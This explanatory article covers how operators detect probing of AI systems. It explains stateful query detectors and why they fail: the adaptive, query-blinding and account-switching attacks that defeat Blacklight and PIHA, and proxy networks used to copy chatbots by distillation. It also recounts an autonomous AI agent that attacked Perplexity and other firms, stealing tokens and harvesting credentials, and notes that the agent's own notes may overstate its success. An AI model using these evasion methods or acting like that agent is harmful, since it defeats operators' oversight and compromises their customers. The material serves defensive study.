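# Detecting probing of AI systems and rotating credentials or configurations in response

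## What probing and rotation are

In AI security, probing means sending queries to a system to learn something its operator has not disclosed. Rotation means replacing a credential or configuration so that knowing the old one is no longer useful. A credential is a secret, such as an API key, token or password, that gives its holder access. Configuration covers any setting the operator can change, such as the prompt, the decoding settings that control how a model picks its next word, the model version, a filter, a tool's permissions or the underlying server.

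In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can act through tools, here an order database and a refund service. Its hidden instructions contain the refund limits and a database key that should not be there. One evening the agent receives 400 requests for those instructions, each worded a little differently. It refuses most of them and answers a few with a sentence that may or may not come from the instructions. The operator has to decide whether this is probing and, if so, what to replace. The requests could come from one determined person, a customer's broken script, or a class of students who all read the same article. Replacing the instructions makes any leaked sentences out of date, but if the key leaked, only a new key helps. If the prober has found a wording that gets past the agent's refusals, it may still work after both the instructions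 and the key are replaced.

A prober, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, needs only "query access" to begin. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this term for the ability to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. Every customer has query access, so an operator cannot simply shut probers out.

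### What probers want and what they see

Many probers are looking for an input that gets past a defence, such as a picture that an image classifier mislabels or a request that a chatbot answers when it should refuse. They learn from the system's reaction to each attempt. A flat refusal rules out one wording, while a partial answer suggests that a similar wording might do better. A classifier often reveals more, because it returns a confidence score with its label and the prober can watch the score move as the picture changes. Timing also helps, since a refusal that arrives at once probably came from a filter in front of the model, and one that arrives after several seconds more likely came from the model or from a check on its output.

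Other probers want a secret that the system holds, such as a key, the system prompt or the rule behind a watermark. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, and Vassilev and colleagues note that companies can regard it as a commercial secret. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts in generated text so that it can recognise the text later. Keys and prompts can leak in an answer or through errors. For example, a system that returns "access denied" for one file name and "not found" for another confirms that the first file exists. A watermark rule never appears in any single answer, so the prober has to collect many ordinary answers and look for the pattern.

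Agents make secrets easier to reach. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, point out that an agent's context window, the stretch of text a model reads at once, often contains both credentials and web pages or documents from strangers. Someone other than the user can therefore probe for a key by planting instructions in a document, an attack known as prompt injection.

Probing can also be a way to copy a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and a prober who does this without permission wants the answers themselves. This kind of probing looks the most like ordinary heavy use, because it may produce no refusals or errors. Some copying does leave a pattern in the queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes an attack on classifiers in which the prober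 makes each new query by slightly altering an earlier one, choosing the change that exposes the copy's largest errors.

The operator can partly control how much a prober learns from querying the system. Vassilev and colleagues list several restrictions, including withholding the numerical probabilities the model assigns to each word, limiting the settings a user can adjust, and capping the total number of queries. They add that such limits can also interfere with legitimate uses.

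### What an operator can observe

An attack on Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine and an agent platform, left nearly every kind of trace an operator could want. The company published its account on December 2, 2026, and all the figures are its own. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes how someone used an autonomous agent for two weeks to try to obtain cloud credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers several providers' models through one interface. Perplexity reports that its checks blocked every attempt.

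The content of the requests was one sign of probing. The agent guessed the names of secret and configuration files, and the cloud storage logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours, for more than 3,300 different names. Operators can also inspect a model's replies, for instance by checking them for runs of words that appear in the system prompt, though Vassilev and colleagues caution that nobody has rigorously proven that such defences work.

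Timing was another sign of probing. After some days of quiet reconnaissance, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, which no customer does by hand. But a patient prober can send requests slowly, and this one also spread them across accounts and addresses. It moved to a new account whenever it hit a rate limit, and used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, according to NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026). Many of those accounts might have looked normal on their own. Infobae's *Un agente de vigilancia de Perplexity bloquea el ataque de una IA* (2026) reports that the company linked them because they used temporary e-mail addresses and shared the same callback servers, which were set up to receive a signal if a probe succeeded.

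Operators of agents can also check the log of tool calls. If the retailer's agent opens the configuration folder for the first time right after an odd request, that is stronger evidence of probing than the wording of the request.

Operators can detect similar queries with a stateful detector, which compares each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes the general form. The detector converts each query into a list of numerical features, stores them, and measures how close each new query is to the stored ones. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, the operator rejects the query or bans the account. The method relies on repetition, since finding a working input usually takes many small variations on one starting point. The 400 requests to the retailer's agent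 would probably stand out on this measure, even though each one alone might look like curiosity. The sequence of results can also help detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) starts from the observation that the outputs an attacker receives are correlated over time.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in comparing one query with another. Harmless queries sometimes resemble each other closely, so the detector flags innocent people. An adaptive attacker, one who changes method after seeing how the defence responds, can also adjust the size and direction of each variation to stay just outside the threshold. Such an attacker learns from every block. Perplexity's summary of the attack it faced, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests*, describes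 "probing that adapts every time a request fails". Files on the attacker's server support this description. Help Net Security reports that the agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, and that later tasks used 19 of them as starting points for something new.

### What an operator can replace

An operator can replace almost anything a prober can learn about, but the effort varies widely. A program can swap an API key in seconds if someone has planned for it. A new system prompt takes testing, and a new model version takes much more. An operator can also retrain a filter, rebuild a server from a clean copy, or withdraw one account's access without affecting other users. These changes don't recover information that has already been taken, so a developer who has collected a million answers keeps them. Rotation also helps little against an attack that transfers, meaning that it keeps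 working after the configuration has changed.

Scheduled rotation happens at fixed or random times, whether or not anyone has detected anything. Cryptographers have long rotated keys this way. An organisation authorises each key for a set time, called its "crypto-period". Cryptomathic, a vendor of key-management software, says this period limits both how much material one key protects and the exposure if the key leaks. If a key is replaced every 30 days, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average and 30 at most. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* recommends a separate period for each key and each purpose, and refers readers to NIST's 2020 key-management standard.

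Triggered rotation happens because someone has detected probing or theft. NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management* now allows only this kind for passwords, forbidding services to demand periodic changes and requiring them to force a change when there is evidence of compromise. Periodic changes make more sense for keys, because a program can generate a fresh random key each time, whereas people who must change a password every month tend to choose one similar to the last. Configurations can also change in response to a trigger. NDTV Profit reports that after the attack, Perplexity blocked the domain-name services the attacker had used and tightened its network controls.

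The weakness of rotating in response to a trigger is that the rotation comes late. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for AI agents inside companies, reports that the security team began rotating credentials after the system had found hundreds of serious exposures. There were soon more alerts than people could review by hand, and by the time an alert surfaced, the credential had often already reached outsiders.

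Besides rotating a credential, an operator can limit its scope, meaning the accounts, models, tools or sessions in which a system accepts it. At another of the Perplexity attacker's targets, an unnamed company, the agent found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository. Somebody had deleted the token from the code but never revoked it, so the agent could use it to take administrative control of the customer's workspace and obtain short-lived cloud credentials. Revoking the token would have prevented this. According to Help Net Security, the agent was stopped because the cloud credentials carried no permission to use Bedrock. Perplexity reconstructed these events largely from the agent's own notes and warns that agents can overstate their success, so the details deserve some caution. Still, narrow scope limits the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it, which triggered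 rotation cannot do.

At another company, the agent installed a program that ran its commands for 15 hours and collected stored passwords and keys. Issuing new credentials alone would be a poor remedy, because a program still running on the server could collect those too, so the operator has to replace the server first.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose an operator handles 1,000,000 sessions, and 100 of them are probing. The detector catches 95% of the probing sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions. It flags 95 probing sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so about 9% of the flagged sessions are probing.

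In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are probing, *d* the share of those the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Because *b* is tiny, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. Even if the detector caught every prober (*d* = 100%), only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting *f* to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. A UT Austin lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, gets a share close to 9% from quite different assumptions. If 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector classifies 90% of both hostile and harmless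 traffic correctly, about 92% of alarms are false and 8% are correct.

A rate of 0.1% is also realistic. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) presents an early design for image classifiers, with a threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary queries. That rate is per query, and a session usually contains several queries. If a session holds 20 queries and the errors are independent, nearly 2% of innocent sessions raise an alarm, or about 20,000 in the example, and fewer than one alarm in 200 is correct.

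Triggered rotation responds to those alarms, including the false ones. If every alarm closes an account, the operator locks out about 1,000 customers to stop 95 probers. If every alarm replaces a prompt or key that all users share, each false alarm disrupts everyone. Ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before acting on a signal. Waiting lets evidence build up but gives a real prober more time. Grouping sessions by account or campaign also helps, provided the detector doesn't repeatedly flag the same unusual customers by mistake.

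A decoy reduces *f* directly. It is a fake credential, file or service that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so any use of it is strong evidence of probing. The retailer could put a false database key in the agent's instructions and watch for anyone who tries it. The operator can also keep the response mild. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a design in which using a decoy key blocks the client for 15 minutes, so a false alarm interrupts one legitimate client briefly and doesn't affect other users.

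## Detecting repeated, similar queries to image classifiers

Stateful detection grew out of a problem with image classifiers that companies offer as online services. Suppose a marketplace uses such a classifier to block photographs of weapons, and a seller wants one photograph to pass. The seller looks for an adversarial example, a copy that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. If *c*(*x*) is the label for the original image *x*, an adversarial example *x′* satisfies

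*c*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*) and ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*x′* − *x*‖ measures how much the two images differ and ε is the largest change allowed. Most of the image experiments below set ε to 0.05, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers resist such images, but others had found serious flaws in most of them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, instead proposes detecting the search that produces an adversarial example, without changing the classifier.

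### Why the search needs similar queries

Someone with a copy of the classifier can calculate how its output responds to each pixel value. A prober with only query access has to find this out by sending slightly altered versions of an image and comparing the results. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so testing each one separately would take 3,072 queries. The results hold only close to that image, so the prober has to measure again after each small step. Some attacks use fewer queries by altering many values at once in random directions and averaging the results, but the alterations still have to be small. Other attacks start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move towards the original in small steps along the boundary between the two labels.

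The search takes longer if the service returns only a label, because most small changes to the image don't change the label. In the 2019 experiments, an attack that estimates the direction of change needed about 325,000 queries on average, and one that follows the boundary needed about 14,700. A stateful detector looks for queries that are unusually similar to each other. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) found that consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary images picked at random.

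### The detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner

The detector sits in front of the classifier. When a query arrives, a neural network called an encoder first turns the image into 256 numbers. Comparing pixels directly would be simpler, but shifting a picture slightly can change a great many pixel values while a person sees the same picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images to minimise

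‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²).

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the encodings of an image and a copy of it that has been, for example, rotated, shifted or brightened, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls the encodings of copies together, and the second pushes the encodings of different images apart until the distance between them reaches *m*, which the researchers set to √10.

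The detector then compares the new encoding with those stored for the same account and averages its distance to the 50 nearest. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the operator can then ban the account and clear its stored queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the threshold as 1.44.

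The researchers set the threshold on the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, to get the 0.1% false positive rate mentioned earlier. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces a prober to spread queries further apart, but the gain levels off at around 50 neighbours. Using more neighbours also delays detection, because the detector can't flag anything until it has that many stored queries to compare, which takes about 50 queries for every new account.

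Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the first triggered an average of 6,377 detections before it found one adversarial example, and the boundary attack triggered 288. Both averages work out to one detection for every 51 queries, so the detector flagged the prober almost as soon as it could. If every detection closes an account, a prober would need roughly as many accounts as there were detections, and the added expense would depend on the price of an account.

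The researchers also attacked their own detector with a method they called query blinding. The prober disguises each query so that the detector doesn't match it with earlier ones, but can still use the classifier's answer to estimate the answer for the undisguised image. With simple disguises, such as rotating the picture or changing its brightness, the gradient-estimating attack succeeded in at most 55% of attempts, with more than 100 detections for each success. A neural network trained to produce disguises did better, with 76% success and 97 detections. Against a version of the detector that compared raw pixels, the same network triggered only 12 detections, which is good evidence that the encoder was worth using. Disguises also make the answers less precise, which can send the prober's search in the wrong direction.

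Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated what it would cost a prober to avoid the 97 detections. Suppose the operator stores each account's last 10,000 queries, and the prober knows exactly when the next detection is due. Before each detection, the prober could send 10,000 harmless queries to push the old ones out of the store. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, one adversarial example would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the detector.

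A prober can evade a similarity detector by training a separate classifier, finding an adversarial example that fools it, and sending only that example to the real service. The researchers suggested combining their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples. In their test, this cut the success rate of one such attack from 59% to 16% but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

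### From distances to hashes

Banning accounts works badly against a prober who has many of them. Li and colleagues give an example in which a prober switched accounts after each ban and got 322 of 328 queries answered. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of their work, found that 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the 2019 detector when the prober kept switching accounts after bans. The obvious remedy is to compare each query with all users' earlier queries, but the 2019 detector was too slow for that. With a million stored queries, it took 12 seconds to check one small image, which the classifier could label in 50 milliseconds.

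Blacklight replaces the distances with hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns data into a short string that is impractical to reverse, and the slightest change in the data produces an unrelated string. Blacklight therefore hashes many overlapping pieces of each picture rather than the whole picture, so that two similar pictures still have most of their hashes in common.

For a 32 × 32 picture, Blacklight first adds a secret random pattern and rounds each value to steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, which removes most tiny alterations. It then puts the 3,072 values in a row and hashes each of the 3,053 runs of 20 neighbouring values. The 50 largest hashes become the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier query, from any account, Blacklight refuses to answer. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, or less than 1% of the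 hashes, so a prober who makes small changes will usually produce a matching fingerprint. Looking up a hash takes about the same time regardless of how many are stored, and a check against a million small pictures took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on four tasks, which were recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs in ImageNet. Without Blacklight, the most efficient attacks succeeded in nearly every attempt on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With it, none of the eight attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, even though the prober continued after each rejection. Blacklight usually detected an attack within eight queries. It needed 18 to 42 queries to detect the original boundary attack, and caught only about 64% of that attack's individual queries on the three sets of smaller pictures.

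The false positive rate depended on what kind of images ordinary customers send. It was below 0.1% on the test pictures and 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs, but rose to 1.74% on frames from videos of faces, because neighbouring frames are alike. Each false positive does less harm than in the 2019 design, since the customer loses one answer but keeps the account.

PIHA, a 2023 detector, uses a different kind of hash that stays similar when pictures look similar. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, it blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and records patterns in the result. Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 0% to 39% for six standard attacks against it. Some of the successes took only about three queries, which leaves a similarity detector very few queries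 to compare.

Blacklight also includes a scheduled rotation, in which the operator periodically empties the store, for instance once a day, and renews the secret value used in the hashes. A patient prober could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. Li and colleagues calculated that, at one reset a day, the fastest of five attacks would take 1,092 resets, or about three years. With hourly resets, it would take about 45 days. Fingerprints made with the old secret value cannot be usefully compared with new ones, so renewing the value more often also shortens the time during which earlier queries can be used to detect a prober.

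### What a prober learns from a rejection

A prober whose account is banned or whose query is rejected learns that the query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already estimated that a prober could learn at most about 5.6 bits from each banned account, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An operator could reduce this by delaying the ban until the account's number of queries reaches a power of two. If no account may send more than 2²⁰ queries, there are only 21 possible moments for a ban, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. However, the delay may give the prober up to twice as many answers from each account. The researchers thought a prober would still need thousands of accounts to work out how the encoder behaves, and judged the danger small.

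Li and colleagues also considered probers who use rejections to work out Blacklight's settings. Such attacks succeeded in up to 25% of attempts without the secret pattern that Blacklight adds before rounding, and in none with it.

Feng and colleagues showed that a prober can attack a classifier without knowing which detector is running or how it compares pictures. Their attack first sends pictures altered by different amounts and notes which ones the detector rejects, until it finds roughly the smallest alteration that usually gets an answer. It then runs an ordinary attack with alterations of about that size, and replaces any rejected query with a new one. A detector that rejects single queries makes this easier, because the prober learns immediately whether each query was rejected and doesn't lose an account.

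The table gives the range of success rates across six attacks, each tried on 100 samples. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity faces, and IIoT-SDA is a malware detector.

| Detector | Data | Unmodified attacks | With query blinding | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0–33% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 0–25% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight | CelebA-HQ | 0% | 0–14% | 73–100% |
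| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 0–35% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 0–22% | 46–100% |
| PIHA | CelebA-HQ | 0–39% | 0% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 0–91% | 0–14% | 30–100% |

The unmodified attacks in this comparison stopped at the first rejection, so part of the increase could come simply from continuing after rejections. Feng and colleagues checked this by running attacks that replaced rejected queries but didn't adjust the size of their alterations. One attack that searches at random succeeded 71% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA. But the three attacks that estimate the direction of change had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. Their success rates rose to between 50% and 100% only when they also used the rejections to adjust the size of their alterations.

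The extra cost was small. One attack that needed about 900 queries on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier needed about 1,500 with Blacklight in place, and the additional queries would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase was about $18. The 2019 detector also looked weaker by then, because attacks had become more efficient. Standard attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts to beat it.

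Changing the detector's settings did little to stop the attacks. A stricter threshold for Blacklight raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Different rounding steps and run lengths left success rates at 80% or higher. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates between 63% and 95%, since the prober can treat the pair as a single detector and measure where its rejections begin. All these tests kept the settings fixed during an attack, so they don't measure how much a prober would lose if the operator changed them halfway through.

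An operator could try to hide the rejection by returning a random label. Feng and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because a prober could recognise the random labels from the pattern of answers. Random labels would also harm ordinary customers, since someone who sent the same picture twice might get a wrong label the second time. The operator could instead flag the query silently and keep answering, which hides the detector but lets the prober continue the search and learn more about the classifier.

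### The trade-off between detection and false positives

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off* puts the difficulty into mathematical form. As in the formula for alarms earlier, let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, here for single queries. The first theorem concerns a simplified detector that rounds each of an image's *n* values to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all the rounded values match an earlier one. Ordinary images lie close to whole numbers, well apart from each other. The prober adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation β to each value. Then

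*d* ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ⁿ (1 − *f*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that the noise moves one value by more than half a unit, far enough to change its rounding if it started on a whole number.

With a single value (*n* = 1), a false positive rate of 0.1% and β = 0.5, the detector can catch at most 68% of the altered queries. Doubling β lowers this limit to 38%, and then accepting a false positive rate of 10% raises it only to 44%. For a real image, the limit is far too loose to be useful. A query can escape this detector if just one value moves by more than half a unit, but the formula uses the probability that all *n* values do. With 3,072 values, that probability is practically zero, so the limit on *d* is almost 100%.

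The second theorem covers detectors that flag a query when its features lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's. It assumes that the function *H*, which turns images into features, roughly preserves distances:

*K*₁‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*) − *H*(*y*)‖ ≤ *K*₂‖*x* − *y*‖.

If *M* is the average distance between two ordinary images, keeping false positives at *f* means that τ can be at most *K*₂*M*/(1 − *f*). A larger threshold would flag too many ordinary pairs. The detector can catch an altered query only if the alteration δ is no longer than τ/*K*₁. Putting the two together gives

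*d* ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ *R*), with *R* = (*K*₂/*K*₁) · *M*/(1 − *f*).

The limit falls when the prober makes larger alterations, and rises when ordinary images are further apart or the operator accepts more false positives. However, the limit is loose. *R* can never be smaller than *M*, so the theorem begins to restrict the detector only when the alterations are about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, and probers change their images much less than that.

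The researchers also tested two real detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, at varying thresholds on a million images from each of two collections, extrapolating from 100,000 images in one case. Catching more altered queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones, and larger alterations made this tradeoff worse. The tradeoff also explains why the adaptive attacks worked. The prober makes alterations large enough to escape the threshold, and the operator can't raise the threshold much without turning away customers.

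### Sequences, malware and text

*Query Provenance Analysis*, the 2024 work mentioned earlier, addresses the adaptive attacks by analyzing whole sequences of queries instead of comparing queries in pairs. The idea is plausible because a prober who evades pairwise comparison still has to base each query on what earlier ones revealed, which an ordinary customer doesn't do. A prober who knows about the method could still try to imitate ordinary sequences, for example by mixing in unrelated pictures, so tests against attacks designed for pairwise detectors aren't enough to establish how robust the method is.

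Researchers have also applied stateful detection to malware classifiers, where a prober wants a harmful program to pass as harmless. MalProtect is one example. IIoT-SDA, the malware detector in the table, arranges a program's code as a grid of numbers and compares encodings much as the 2019 detector does for images. It was the weakest of the three detectors against unmodified attacks, and one of those attacks succeeded 91% of the time.

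Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on a classifier of film reviews by converting each word to a list of numbers and hashing runs of those numbers. Blacklight reduced the success rate of three word-changing attacks to 0%, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. Feng and colleagues confirmed the result for one of these attacks, then adapted it to adjust how much of the text it changed. The adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time and altered 20% of the words on average. That is a large change to a short review, so the attack is less convincing than its counterpart for images, whose changes a person would hardly notice.

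Probing is harder to detect on a chatbot than on a classifier of film reviews. A prober trying to get past a refusal can ask for the same thing in entirely different words, which a detector that matches runs of words would probably miss. Legitimate software also often sends a chatbot thousands of prompts that differ only in a name or an order number. An encoder trained to recognise similar meaning might catch the rewordings, but it would also score those legitimate prompts as very similar.

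## Linking thousands of accounts to one copying campaign

A developer who wants to copy a chatbot needs many answers, and can collect them through thousands of accounts without triggering a refusal. In February 2026, the US company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using this method to copy its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax obtained more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the campaigns broke both that restriction and its terms of service.

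| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a campaign gained. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its answers receive. DeepSeek also allegedly gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them step by step. A model trained on that material can learn how to work through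 a problem as well as what to answer.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *anthropic accuses chinese ai labs of claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic made further allegations in September. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on them and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry has said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis".

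### Why a single prompt looks harmless

Anthropic published a prompt similar to the ones it saw. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and offer insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A company building a tool for sales reports could have written it, so there is no reason for a filter that judges each prompt alone to block it. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

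The number of accounts sending similar prompts can show that many of them are connected, even when none has done anything unusual on its own. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and on a normal day 1 in 10,000 of them sends a prompt built like this one. The provider then expects about 100 such accounts a day, and if they act independently, the number will usually stay within 20 of that. If it finds 600 one day, chance can't explain the extra 500, so something must connect many of these accounts. The provider still can't tell which 100 are the ordinary ones. If it bans all 600, about one in six of the banned accounts will belong to an innocent customer.

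The extra accounts could also be innocent. A popular article may have recommended the prompt, or a software company may have built it into a product with 500 users, so the provider needs a second sign unrelated to the wording. Suppose 400 of the extra accounts share payment cards with each other, while only 1 in 1,000 ordinary accounts shares a card with anyone in the group. The provider would expect 0.1 matches among the 100 ordinary accounts, so an account that matches on both wording and card almost certainly belongs with the other 400. This reasoning fails when both signs have the same innocent cause, as when a university pays for 300 students' accounts with one card and gives all the students the same exercise.

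Sometimes only part of the prompt repeats. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The questions covered many kinds of task, so comparing their subjects would have revealed little, but they shared an instruction to keep the model's thinking in the user's language. Google concluded that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A detector that compares whole queries, as the image detectors do, could miss a short instruction repeated in front of thousands of different questions. Google says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It does not name the attacker, and it reports similar attempts by companies and researchers around the world.

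### The signs that connect accounts

Anthropic says it identified the company behind each campaign from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as when it was sent and which software sent it.

The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which a program sends each request to an account with spare capacity. Load balancing lets a prober collect more answers without reaching any account's limit, but it also makes the accounts busy and idle at the same times, which is rare among separate users.

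Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic says the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. A shared payment card suggests that one operator runs several accounts, but the provider needs other evidence like this to identify that operator.

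Three US agencies published further signs in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds round-the-clock use and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Each of these signs also has innocent explanations. For example, a legitimate program may run all night, and a traveller's network address changes suddenly.

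The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they observe. If a campaign divides its requests equally among three providers, each sees only a third of it. Resellers that combine several models in one service make this worse, since some automatically remove user information before passing a request on.

### How proxy networks replace banned accounts

Probers often buy their access from proxy services, which the agencies call "transfer stations". These services forward requests to a US model and return the answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often use API keys stolen from real customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed copying requests with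 those of unrelated customers and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. This in effect rotated the prober's identity, so the provider could no longer use what it knew about the old accounts.

Large bans can fail in the same way. Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts disguised with home internet connections, disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies have automated such switches and test the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider has started to interfere with them. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, over nine times its February total for all three companies.

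Anthropic says it now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. When accounts are banned individually, the people who run a proxy network can compare them with the surviving ones and work out what to change, much as attackers on image classifiers learn from rejected pictures. Waiting until the whole group is known avoids this, but the copying continues in the meantime. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a week's delay would have yielded about 20 million more.

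Proxies also make it harder to establish who sent a request. In a case that Anthropic investigated because of its biological content, what looked like one user was a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. This was good evidence about the reseller but not about any particular customer. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, an electronics company with its own AI models. A provider that treats all traffic through one proxy as a single campaign will blame some companies for others' requests.

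Some copying needs no suspicious prompts. According to the same report, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations that other people had with Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Customers of such a service send ordinary prompts because they want the answers, while the service keeps copies for training. A provider might discover that the accounts belong to a reseller, but it won't find the copying by looking for unusual prompts.

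### Requests per account

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, but the campaigns differed a great deal. Anthropic says Moonshot obtained 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which would mean an average of at least 3,400 per account.

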